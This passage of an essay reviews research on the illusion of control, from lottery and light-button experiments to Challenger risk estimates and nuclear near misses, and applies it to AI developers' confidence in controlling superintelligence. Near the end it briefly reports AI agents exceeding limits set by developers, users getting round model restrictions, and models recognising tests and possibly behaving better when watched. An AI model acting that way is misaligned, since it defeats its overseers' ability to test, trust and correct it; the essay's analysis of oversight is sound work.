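Choice did seem to have an effect when the researchers asked for exact probabilities. In one experiment, a computer hid a dollar in one of three boxes. People who had picked a box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who had received one at random gave theirs 32.1%. But Klusowski and colleagues noticed that such a difference could arise without choice changing anyone's beliefs. For example, a third of the players might already believe, wrongly, that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. These players would all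 take the middle box and report 50% if they could choose, but would report 33% on average if they received a box at random. If everyone else reported 33% in both cases, the average would be about 39% among people who chose and 33% among those who didn't.

To test this explanation, the researchers asked some people in the last two experiments to estimate each box's chance of winning before they had a box. A third of them in one experiment, and about a quarter in the other, gave the boxes unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal. The researchers also compared the chance that people gave the box they thought most likely to win. If choosing created an illusion, this figure should have been higher after a choice. In the first of the two experiments it was 39.9% before any selection, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after receiving a box at random. There was no increase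 in the second experiment either.

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people recruited through a different website. The proportion who gave the boxes unequal chances was 20.7% before any selection, 22.0% after choosing a box and 22.2% after receiving one at random. In a Bayesian comparison of people who had chosen a box with people who had been given one, the data were about 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it did.

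Monson and colleagues also found that people with more symptoms of problem gambling were more likely to mistakenly give unequal chances, as were people who agreed with statements such as "your birthday affects your destiny". They call such beliefs passive superstition, because the believer attributes the outcome to fate or the stars and not to their own actions. Someone may therefore expect too much success, which meets Langer's definition of the illusion of control, without feeling in control at all.

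Familiarity also had no effect on the illusion of control in two experiments. In *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*, Chodzyńska and Polak (2020) asked 120 students in Kraków to choose one of 25 cards, one of which would win. The cards showed either letters or runes. Students put their chance of winning at about 30% with the letters and 31% with the runes, when the true chance was 4%. The second experiment used all 32 letters of the Polish alphabet, in case a complete set mattered, and found no effect either.

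Stating the odds did make a difference. Some of the students saw a sentence in bold red text saying that the chance of winning was 4%, and they put their own chance at 22% on average. The others, who could easily have worked out the odds from the number of cards, put their own chance at 40%. Chodzyńska and Polak think that people judge their chances by how controllable a situation feels, and ignore the real odds unless someone points them out. But all the students chose their own cards, so the experiment cannot show that choosing made them optimistic. Some were probably confused by percentages, or treated a question about how much they believed they would win as a question about hope. Even the students who had read the 4% figure gave the "objective" chance as 9.5% on average when asked later.

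### Clark and Wohl's reply

Clark and Wohl accept the main finding that the act of choosing changes very little. But they question whether Langer's account ever required a large effect, and suggest that Klusowski and colleagues may have been attacking a straw man. Lottery players often pick family birthdays, or avoid the numbers one to six because they think that sequence is less likely to win. Their choices follow from beliefs they already hold. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of many things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that the game involves more than chance.

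This supports the existence of the illusion better than it supports Langer's account of its cause. Her study varied whether people had a choice, and textbooks have used it to explain why lotteries let players pick their own numbers, so Klusowski and colleagues tested a claim that people actually make. If people hold mistaken beliefs before they choose, taking away the choice would hide those beliefs but not remove them. And if people's most optimistic estimates are no higher after choosing than before, choice does not seem to strengthen the beliefs either.

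Clark and Wohl describe better evidence from people who gamble. After the failures with coins and dice, Ladouceur's team asked gamblers to say whatever they were thinking while they played a slot machine or roulette, and classed most of their statements about the games as irrational or mistaken. Chodzyńska and Polak report that, in the same research, 90% of participants said a game was completely random when asked in a neutral setting, but 70% attributed its results to strategy while they were playing. People may therefore recognise that a game is random when asked calmly, but think differently while playing it. Online experiments in which people open one box for a dollar involve little excitement, so they might miss this effect. Later questionnaire studies also found that people with gambling problems hold more beliefs of this kind, although this does not show whether the beliefs lead to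 the gambling or the reverse.

Choice therefore seems a poor explanation of the illusion of control, and familiarity seems little better. Competition and active involvement have been studied less, and neither Klusowski and colleagues nor Monson and colleagues tested them. Much of the evidence on competition still comes from Langer's study of 36 men making small bets. Langer's sixth study found greater confidence with active involvement, but a 2009 experiment by Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens found that involvement made people take more risks in a gambling game without giving them an illusion of control. Andrew Critch, who expected the illusion of control to hold up, was partly right, since many people do overrate their chances in games they cannot influence, although the best-known explanation for this has found little support in later tests.

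### From lottery tickets to engineers

Nobody can influence a lottery, so any feeling of influence over one is mistaken. But AI engineers have some real control over what they build. They can test a model, retrain it and in most cases switch it off. Clark and Wohl discuss similar cases in poker, blackjack and sports betting, where skill affects the result but players still overrate their own. They write that this kind of error is "not categorically 'illusory'", and they say the same of stock traders. Comparing a poker player's forecasts with her winnings can show that she is overconfident. Showing that someone is overconfident in putting the chance of controlling superintelligence at 95% would require knowing the true chance, which is in dispute.

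Outside a lottery, signs of skill are usually good evidence of control. An engineer who has worked on a model for two years can probably correct it better than a newcomer, and is right to feel more confident. Langer's hypothesis would matter when this confidence outlasts the reason for it. A team that has often corrected its current models might feel equally sure it could correct a much more capable successor, even if the old methods no longer worked. Lottery experiments cannot show whether people make this mistake, because skill never affects the result of a lottery.

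We also can't use them to estimate how large the error might be, because an effect of 0.62 standard deviations on bets, prices and ratings does not translate into an error in c. It gives no reason to expect that directors who should say 0.7 would say 0.95 rather than 0.72.

The Kraków experiment suggests one way in which the engineers are worse off than the students. Telling the students the true odds nearly halved their estimates, but nobody can tell an engineer the true value of c. Engineers have to estimate it partly from tests and partly by judgement. If people rely on how controllable a situation feels when they haven't been told the odds, engineers working on a new technology will have many opportunities to do so. However, this extrapolates from students choosing cards, and experienced engineers may be better at noticing what they do not know.

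Klusowski and colleagues' explanation for the boxes may apply to AI developers more easily than Langer's hypothesis does. People who believe that advanced AI can be controlled are presumably more willing to build it, while those who doubt it may refuse or work elsewhere. Developers as a group would then report a higher c than outsiders, even if building AI had no effect on anyone's opinion. Their confidence might still be too high, but changing how they work would not correct it, because they would have held the belief before they started. To test this, someone would have to ask researchers about control before they joined an AI company and again after a few years there.

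## When people overestimate control and when they underestimate it

People have no control over a lottery, so if they misjudge their control, they can only overestimate it. Psychologists testing whether people generally overestimate their control need tasks in which the true amount varies, so that people can err in either direction.

### Measuring control

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the best-known task of this kind in 1979. In each round a participant decides whether to press a button, and a light then comes on or stays off. At the end she rates her control over the light from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). The experimenters know the right answer because they set two probabilities:

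control = P(light if she presses) − P(light if she does not)

If the light comes on in 75% of the rounds when she presses and 25% of the rounds when she doesn't, she has 50 percentage points of control. If it comes on 75% of the time in both cases, she has none. Psychologists call the difference between the two percentages the contingency between an action and an outcome.

People often misjudge how much control they have. In experiments that Herbert Jenkins and William Ward published in 1965, people chose between two buttons and saw after each choice whether they had scored. Their ratings of control followed the number of times they scored and had little to do with how much their choices actually affected the result.

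In *Let me take the wheel*, Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern when they gave 78 Cambridge students a version of the light task in which pressing had no effect on the light. When the light came on in a quarter of the rounds, the students rated their control at 15 out of 100 if each light won them 5 pence, and at 9 if each failure cost them 5 pence. When it came on in three-quarters of the rounds, the ratings rose to 43 and 35 respectively. Students who pressed more often also claimed somewhat more control (a correlation of 0.23).

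People who act often may overestimate their control because they see more successes follow their actions. Suppose the light comes on in 80% of rounds whatever the player does, and she presses in 90 rounds out of 100. The light will come on in about 72 of the rounds when she presses and about 8 of the 10 when she doesn't. The two rates are equal, but 72 successes make a stronger impression than 8. If she had pressed in half the rounds, she would have seen about 40 lights with a press and 40 without, and her lack of control would have been easier to notice.

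Helena Matute tested this explanation in *Illusion of Control* (1996). She told some people to obtain an outcome and others to behave like scientists and find out how much control they had over it, although nobody had any. The people trying to obtain the outcome responded at almost every opportunity and came to believe they controlled it. The others responded about half the time and judged their control accurately. A later paper with the same main title, by Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013), suggests that personal involvement may strengthen the illusion because people who care about an outcome act more often. Most psychologists had attributed the effect of involvement to people's wish to protect their self-esteem.

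An AI company is usually trying to obtain an outcome. If it gave every model the same safety training and every model behaved well, its staff would have a long record of success without knowing how the models would have behaved without the training. They could find out by leaving it out of some models, but that costs money and produces nothing to sell.

A sense of control that comes from frequent success can also persist after the success fades. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports two experiments in which people rated their control over a light higher when it came on more often. Those with higher ratings then kept going for longer as their rewards diminished, and they also persisted when others were outperforming them. However, frequent success cannot explain every illusion of control. Orgaz, Estévez and Matute, who used a high success rate in *Pathological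 gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* (2013), caution that their results do not show how the illusion works in gambling, where wins are rare.

### Depression and the choice of yardstick

Alloy and Abramson compared students with and without symptoms of depression. Students without symptoms overestimated their control when they had none but the light came on often or won them money. They underestimated their control when they had some but the outcome was unwelcome. The depressed students judged their control accurately throughout, which led to the theory of depressive realism, that depressed people see their situation more accurately than others do.

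Later evidence has mostly gone against the theory. In 2005 Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found that people with and without depression differed only when long pauses separated the rounds. Those without depression may have counted the pauses as times when they did nothing and the light stayed off, which would make pressing look more effective than it was. Moore and Fresco's 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found an average difference of only 0.07 standard deviations between depressed and other people, with both groups too positive. A preregistered study by Dev, Moore, Johnson and Garrett in 2022 found no relation between depressive symptoms and illusory control.

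Critics have also disputed how control is measured. If the light comes on in 75% of rounds with a press and 50% without, the usual measure subtracts one from the other and gives 25 points of control. But pressing can only help in the half of rounds when the light would otherwise have stayed off, and it helps in half of those. Someone who answers "50" therefore overestimates their control by the usual measure but is correct by one that the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed in 1997. Other critics think people may be reporting how well they can predict the light rather than how much they control it. These objections matter less when pressing has no effect, since both measures then give zero.

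### Underestimating a great deal of control

Gino, Sharek and Moore argued in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (2011) that psychologists had made overestimation of control look universal by concentrating on situations where people have little or none. Across three studies, they found that people who had a great deal of control underestimated it.

In one task, people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the researchers varied how often clicking worked. According to *The illusion of the illusion of control*, people overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. They judged their control accurately when clicking worked every time.

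The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern. When people have no control, they can't give an estimate below zero, so any random errors are overestimates and raise the average. Near the top of the scale, random errors lower the average for the same reason. But at 15% and 85%, people can err in both directions, so random error alone would produce a smaller bias.

The data behind *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* have an uncertain history. Harvard Business School concluded in 2023 that Francesca Gino, one of its co-authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her co-authors then set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to publish what they knew about the data in their joint work. In the entry for this paper, Don Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had the raw data for any of the three studies. Their co-author Zachariah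 Sharek provided no information. Moore also reports that a preregistered replication of the second study largely reproduced the original results. This makes the second study much more credible, although the replication involved one of the original authors and did not cover the other two studies.

### Why imperfect information produces both errors

Gino and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's imperfect estimates of how much control they have. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, had already used imperfect information to explain why people are overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others.

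Suppose that a person starts with an expectation, called a prior, of how much control such tasks usually give her. After seeing some rounds, she moves part of the way from this prior towards what the evidence suggests. On average, her estimate will be

estimate = w × truth + (1 − w) × prior

where w is the weight she gives to the evidence, from 0 to 1. If w is 0.5 and her prior is 0.6, she will judge a true 0.2 to be 0.4 and a true 0.9 to be 0.75. She overestimates her control in the first case and underestimates it in the second, although she reasons in the same way both times.

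Subtracting the truth from both sides gives her average error:

error = (1 − w) × (prior − truth)

She overestimates her control if she has less than she expected and underestimates it if she has more. Better evidence makes the error smaller but does not change its sign. If her prior and the evidence are both normally distributed, the best value of w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, w is 0.5. Four times as many rounds would cut the variance of the evidence to a quarter and raise w to 0.8. She would then estimate her control at 0.28 when it is actually 0.2.

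Someone who reasons like this may be making the best use of what she knows. If her prior matches the range of situations she meets, her overestimates and underestimates will cancel out over time, even though she is wrong in most cases. The people whose clicks always worked judged their control correctly, so a single value of w does not fit every result. They presumably had clearer evidence, since a long run of clicks without a failure leaves little doubt.

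The review *Illusions of Control* offers another explanation, a mental shortcut by which people judge their control from whether they intended an outcome and whether they see a connection between it and their actions. Someone who presses a button hoping for a light, and then sees one, meets both conditions even if the light would have come on anyway. If people use this shortcut, more rounds may not correct them, whereas the formula implies that more evidence always helps. A further explanation comes from the economists Gossner and Steiner, who show that when a mind has to lose some information, the best way of perceiving the world can, under certain conditions, include an illusion of control. Such a bias would not reverse as readily when true control was high.

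### What this implies for confidence in control of AI

Suppose a developer puts c, the chance of keeping control of an advanced AI, at 0.6. She is badly overconfident if the true chance is close to zero, as Anthony Aguirre argues, but underconfident if careful engineering would succeed nine times out of ten. Her reasoning could be the same in both cases. Anyone who calls her confidence an illusion is therefore taking a position on how controllable such an AI would be, which is a technical question that researchers can't answer with psychology experiments on buttons and lights.

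The students watched the light for dozens of rounds, whereas the developer has evidence only from systems weaker than superintelligence. If she does not know how well that evidence applies to superintelligence, she should give it little weight, and her estimate will depend mostly on her prior. If she formed that prior by working with ordinary software and current models, and superintelligence is harder to control than either, the formula predicts that she will be too confident. Her critics also rely heavily on their priors, which could be too low.

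The directors in the worked example estimated c at 0.95 when the best available evidence supported 0.7. Imperfect information alone would rarely produce so large an error. It pulls estimates towards the prior, so their prior would have to be above 0.95. Even with a prior of 1, they would have to give the evidence a weight of only one-sixth. Directors who make this mistake have probably ignored most of the evidence or misread it, for example by crediting their own methods with successes that would have happened anyway.

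*The illusion of the illusion of control* suggests that in everyday life it may be better to err towards believing that we can get things done. This is reasonable when a failed attempt does little harm, because people who underestimate their control may never try. It suits superintelligence less well, because a developer who overestimates c may not get a second chance, whereas one who underestimates it may give up large benefits but can usually test further and change her mind.

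### Agency, stakes and power

People might also overrate their control because the experience of acting misleads them. Researchers can test this with intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they perceive the press as happening slightly later than it did and the tone as slightly earlier. Many psychologists use the size of this shift to measure indirectly how strongly people feel they caused something.

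Tobias-Webb and colleagues measured intentional binding in the same 78 students. On average, the students perceived the press and the tone as 84 milliseconds closer together than their separate judgements of each would imply. But students with stronger intentional binding did not claim more control over the light (a correlation of 0.05). The students also played a game of guessing the position of an ace among 13 face-down cards. In some rounds they could pay 10 pence to move the winning zone to cards of their choice, which did not improve their chances. They paid in 19% of these rounds, although 36% of the students never paid. Those who paid more often also claimed more control over the light (a correlation of 0.34), but intentional binding was not related to paying either. A sample of 78 could have missed a weak relationship, but the results suggest that people make mistakes when they reason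 about their control, and that an unusually strong feeling of agency is not the main cause.

Higher stakes seem to make people less willing to act on a belief in control. *Active Involvement, not Illusory Control, increases Risk Taking in a Gambling Game* (Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens, 2009) describes a dice game that Dunn and Wilson ran in 1990. Players bet more on numbers they had chosen than on numbers they had been given, but the difference disappeared when the stakes were higher. In a 2008 experiment by Grou and Tabak, 67% of people chose to roll a die themselves when it was free, but only 12% would pay extra to do so.

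Such results do not show that the belief weakens, because what people say about their control can differ from what they will risk on it. Someone who thinks that rolling the die herself helps a little may do so when it is free but refuse to pay much for it. In Martinez and colleagues' own experiment, students who could choose which urn to bet on expected to finish with more chips than students who could not, yet they bet no more.

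Involvement can make people more cautious. *Are decisions under risk malleable?* (Fong and McCabe, 1999) found that people more involved in a lottery valued their tickets less, possibly because involvement made them pay more attention to losses. Wanting the prize, however, may increase confidence. *Illusory control as a function of motivation for a specific outcome* cites earlier evidence that the more people need an outcome, the more skill they see in a game of chance and the surer they feel of winning. Its own experiments examined this effect with hungry people playing for food.

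People may therefore be less confident when a mistake would have serious consequences and more confident when they badly want to win. An AI race involves both conditions, but the consequences may restrain developers less than they restrain people betting their own money, because most of the harm from losing control would fall on others.

Power may increase confidence too. In 2009 Fast, Gruenfeld, Sivanathan and Galinsky published four experiments on whether power gives people an illusion of control. Some participants recalled a time when they had power over someone else, and others took the role of a manager or a subordinate. Those who felt powerful thought they had more control over outcomes they could not influence, and this belief helped explain their greater optimism and self-esteem. The fourth experiment ruled out good mood as the cause.

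The experiments on power measured the illusion of control partly by whether people chose to roll a die themselves or let the experimenter do it. Tobias-Webb and colleagues point out that people may choose to roll because they want to be involved or think the experimenter expects it. Power might also make people more eager to act without changing how much control they believe they have. Recalling a moment of power is a mild substitute for running a company, and larger studies have failed to reproduce several well-known psychological effects found with similar methods.

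The formula gives another reason to expect high confidence from people in charge. Executives and heads of government give instructions that other people usually carry out, so they may approach a new situation with a high prior. That prior would mislead them about an AI system that followed instructions less reliably than their employees do.

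## What experience teaches people in charge of risky systems

The students in the button experiments spent a short time with an unfamiliar device and had little to lose. People who run trading desks, space programmes or nuclear arsenals have years of practice and strong reasons to judge their control correctly. If experience removed the illusion of control, the laboratory results would matter much less for AI companies, whose senior staff are experienced. But people can learn from experience only if they find out when they are wrong, and some kinds of work provide much better feedback than others.

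### Traders and executives

Traders find out quickly whether they were right, because they can check their judgement against market prices every day. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003), in *Trading on illusions*, tested 107 traders in four investment banks. Each trader watched an index move on a computer screen and tried to raise it by pressing keys. The instructions said the keys might have some effect, but they had none. The traders then rated how successful they had been, and the researchers took high ratings as a sign of illusory control. Traders who rated themselves as more successful tended to earn less in total and to get worse evaluations from their managers.

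This does not show that the illusion made them worse traders, because people who are doing badly at work may have more need to feel in control. The banks had presumably also dismissed some traders whose illusions had cost too much money, so the real relationship could be stronger than the one in the sample. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues did not set out to compare traders with people outside finance, so their results don't show whether trading reduces the illusion. The results do suggest that some people keep it in a job that gives them frequent evidence against it. Overconfidence more broadly also seems to survive experience in financial markets. Experienced currency dealers are no less overconfident than inexperienced ones, whether one measures experience by age, years of trading or rank.

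Executives usually wait longer than traders to learn how a decision turned out, and they can do more to change the result in the meantime. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared how executives think about risk with the expected-value reasoning of decision theory. Executives paid more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely the loss was. They also believed they could control risks, and distinguished taking a business risk from gambling, where the player has to accept the odds.

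Executives are often right about this. A company that launches a product can still change the price, fix the faults or withdraw it, so its chance of success isn't fixed at launch. The same habit could mislead the directors in the worked example. If they were told that their chance of keeping control (c) was 0.7, they might treat it as a number the engineers could improve. That would be reasonable if the engineers had time to improve it before the company built the system. But if the race had used up that time, the directors would be accepting a 30% chance of catastrophe while thinking they could reduce it later.

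Promotion may add to their confidence. If 1,000 managers each take five risks with even odds, about 31 will succeed all five times by luck alone. Companies that promote these managers for it will have leaders whose records look like evidence of control.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years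 and expected to lose only one.

The estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which were not to blame for the accident, varied almost as widely.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

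Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a new kind of failure is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This estimate doesn't include the faults that NASA knew about and had not fixed.

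Engineers disagreed with each other, although people often tell the story as one of realistic engineers and deluded managers. The manufacturer's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was about 33 times more optimistic than Marshall's. Knowing a machine in detail does not guarantee a realistic view of it, particularly among people whose company sells it.

Estimates for the shuttle's boosters could draw on a long record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was fairer. He thought great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had flown without crews. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily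 very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or should be.

Officials also drew comfort from signs of danger. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight, the gas eroded a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it to the depth of a full radius, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but the crack shows that the design has failed, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will be.

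NASA's standards for the engines slipped in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, people at NASA proposed counting only a complete fracture as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed. They argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and Feynman acknowledged that this might be true.

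It is less clear that NASA's managers suffered from an illusion. Feynman suggested that they might have quoted a tiny risk to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have believed it because they did not talk enough to their engineers. In the first case, the figure is weak evidence of what they believed. Some of the engineers gave their estimates after the accident, which may have made them more pessimistic. But the shuttle's final record supports their estimates. NASA flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

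NASA did better with the shuttle's flight software. After the programmers had checked their own work, a separate group tested it as a hostile customer would. The staff treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and they had found only about six. Feynman saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere, but he noted that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they had gone so well.

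### Why near misses reassure people

An eroded O-ring that holds is a near miss, meaning that chance prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes.

Students, NASA employees and contractors in the first study read about the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had skipped some checks because time was short. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and had a fault in the third that did no harm because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. Both the NASA staff and the students made this mistake. Pilots judging accounts of other people's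 flights also tend to treat close calls like good outcomes.

A second set of studies examined what people do after learning about a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover and decide when to drive it in conditions that could damage its wheels. All the students got the same data on the chance of failure, but those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risks.

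Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about the near misses felt safer but did not necessarily think failure any less probable. The results are therefore not well explained by the idea that the students rightly took past survival as evidence of a lower risk. Directors might likewise go on reporting the same c after a series of close calls while acting as though it had risen, and a survey that measured only c would miss the change.

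The way people describe a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Organisations seem to respond in the same way. A Georgetown University news story describes research by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley on American airlines, which improved their safety after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, people at NASA recognised near misses more often when their leaders stressed safety.

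People can learn from near misses, but they learn least from the ones that look harmless. This makes experience a poor basis for controlling a new technology, because nobody yet knows which harmless-looking faults are dangerous.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a system has run n times without a failure. If each run has the same chance q of failing, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures is

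(1 − q)ⁿ

A clean record becomes less likely as q increases. To find the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for q. For small values of q, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so after 300 clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

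The bound shows how little a clean record can rule out. It is not a best guess, since a system that has never failed may be perfectly safe. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle's 25th mission, and the 24 successful flights before it were compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12%. Those flights also gave almost no help in deciding between the engineers' estimate and the managers'. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, and over 99.9% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 without a loss, which would have taken more than 800 years at one flight a day.

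The directors in the worked example put their chance of keeping control at 0.95. Supporting that figure from trial results alone would take about 59 trials in which a company built a superintelligence and kept control of it. They have none, and if the first trial failed, there might not be a second.

What they have instead is a large number of trials of weaker systems, and these count only as far as superintelligence resembles the weaker systems. Suppose the directors believe there is an 80% chance that it does. If it doesn't, they think their chance of control is only 50%. After 300 clean trials, they assume the worst failure rate that the trials allow and calculate

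c = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892

If they ran 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 300, c would rise only to about 0.9. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the 20% chance that the tests do not apply, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce that chance. Someone who watches the successful tests add up may well feel much safer than a c of 0.9 justifies.

### Nuclear crises

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) observes that people commonly see this as a success, especially in the countries that have the weapons. If each year counts as one trial, 81 years without nuclear use are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 3.7%. The calculation is crude, since the risk was surely far higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year, but it shows that those 81 years could have passed without nuclear use even if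 the risk was large enough to worry any government.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that overconfidence in how well nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself a danger. He reviews what scholars know about the limits of prediction and control in nuclear crises, and asks why governments have failed to learn from them. He challenges the belief that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If a crisis ended peacefully for some other reason, such as luck, leaders who credit this fear will expect it to protect them next time. Pelopidas examines how the French understood the Cuban missile crisis, both at the time and later, because he thinks some sources of overconfidence are especially acute in France.

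Luck is hard to dismiss as one reason the Cuban missile crisis did not end in nuclear war. The Americans who discussed invading Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, American ships forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, dissuaded him. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev later received much of the credit for managing the crisis, but neither knew what was happening aboard B-59, so neither could control it.

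Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. His defenders can say that somebody refused to fire each time, and that training and procedure may make such refusals likely. An optimist can see a working safeguard in the same incident that a pessimist sees as a near disaster. Only a nuclear war would settle the argument, because both sides could interpret more incidents of the same kind in their own favor.

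Institutions can restrain an overconfident leader, as the separate testing group restrained NASA's programmers. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many leaders of new nuclear powers face few such restraints, so biases, including overconfidence, can affect their decisions more freely.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

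The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to judge a danger that had no precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. The physicists could not test this safely, because a single failure would have killed everyone.

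They calculated it instead. A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it, mainly as radiation. Hans Bethe soon concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely, and the physicists were satisfied of this before they exploded the first bomb in July 1945. In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in detail. Where they were unsure of the physics, they made assumptions that favoured ignition, and they still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Even so, they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable".

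The physicists were also in a race, since they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed the story. If it is true, the 30% risk that the company in the worked example would take is about 100,000 times Compton's limit.

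Careful calculation by experts can still go wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The earlier calculation was more robust because it only had to show that the losses were greater than the gains under pessimistic assumptions, not give an accurate answer.

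AI developers cannot yet make a calculation like the one about the atmosphere. The physicists understood the processes that would heat and cool the gas, and could apply that knowledge to temperatures nobody had produced. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, so developers have to rely more on tests and hope that the results still apply to more capable systems.

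### Unequal feedback in AI

AI developers get much more frequent feedback on their chance of winning the AI race than on their chance of keeping control of a superintelligence. Rival companies release models every few weeks, and independent organisations score them on the same tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. An executive who thought in 2024 that their company's lead was secure has probably had several chances to reconsider.

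The scores show who is ahead now, but they don't measure p itself, because today's leader may not be the first to build superintelligence. An optimist can also take each lost lead as a temporary setback. Still, the frequent changes are evidence that leads are short, and anyone whose p is much too high will keep seeing that evidence.

Developers do get some feedback on control. Users find ways around a model's restrictions, testers find unwanted behaviour, and in several incidents in 2026 AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. But this feedback comes from current systems. A developer cannot test whether it could control a much more capable system until that system exists, and the test may then risk losing control of it. When developers correct a misbehaving model, they may also conclude, as NASA did about the O-rings, that faults of this kind are survivable.

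Tests of AI models have another weakness, which tests of shuttle engines did not have because an engine cannot recognise a test. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading AI models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then 300 clean tests put an upper limit on how often it is likely to misbehave when tested, but may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

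Developers could learn more from the feedback they have by writing down, before testing each new model, how often they expect it to evade their controls, and then comparing the forecast with the result. Over several generations of models, this would show whether they tend to be too confident about the next system, which is more useful to know than whether they can control the present one. They still wouldn't know whether their forecasts would hold for the first system too dangerous to test.

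If feedback corrects directors' estimates of their chance of winning (p) but not of their control over the AI (c), it removes the less harmful error in the worked example. Directors who knew their true chance of winning but still overrated their control would sign the agreement for a guaranteed share of 50, but would race if it offered 40.

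## Whether the two errors occur together

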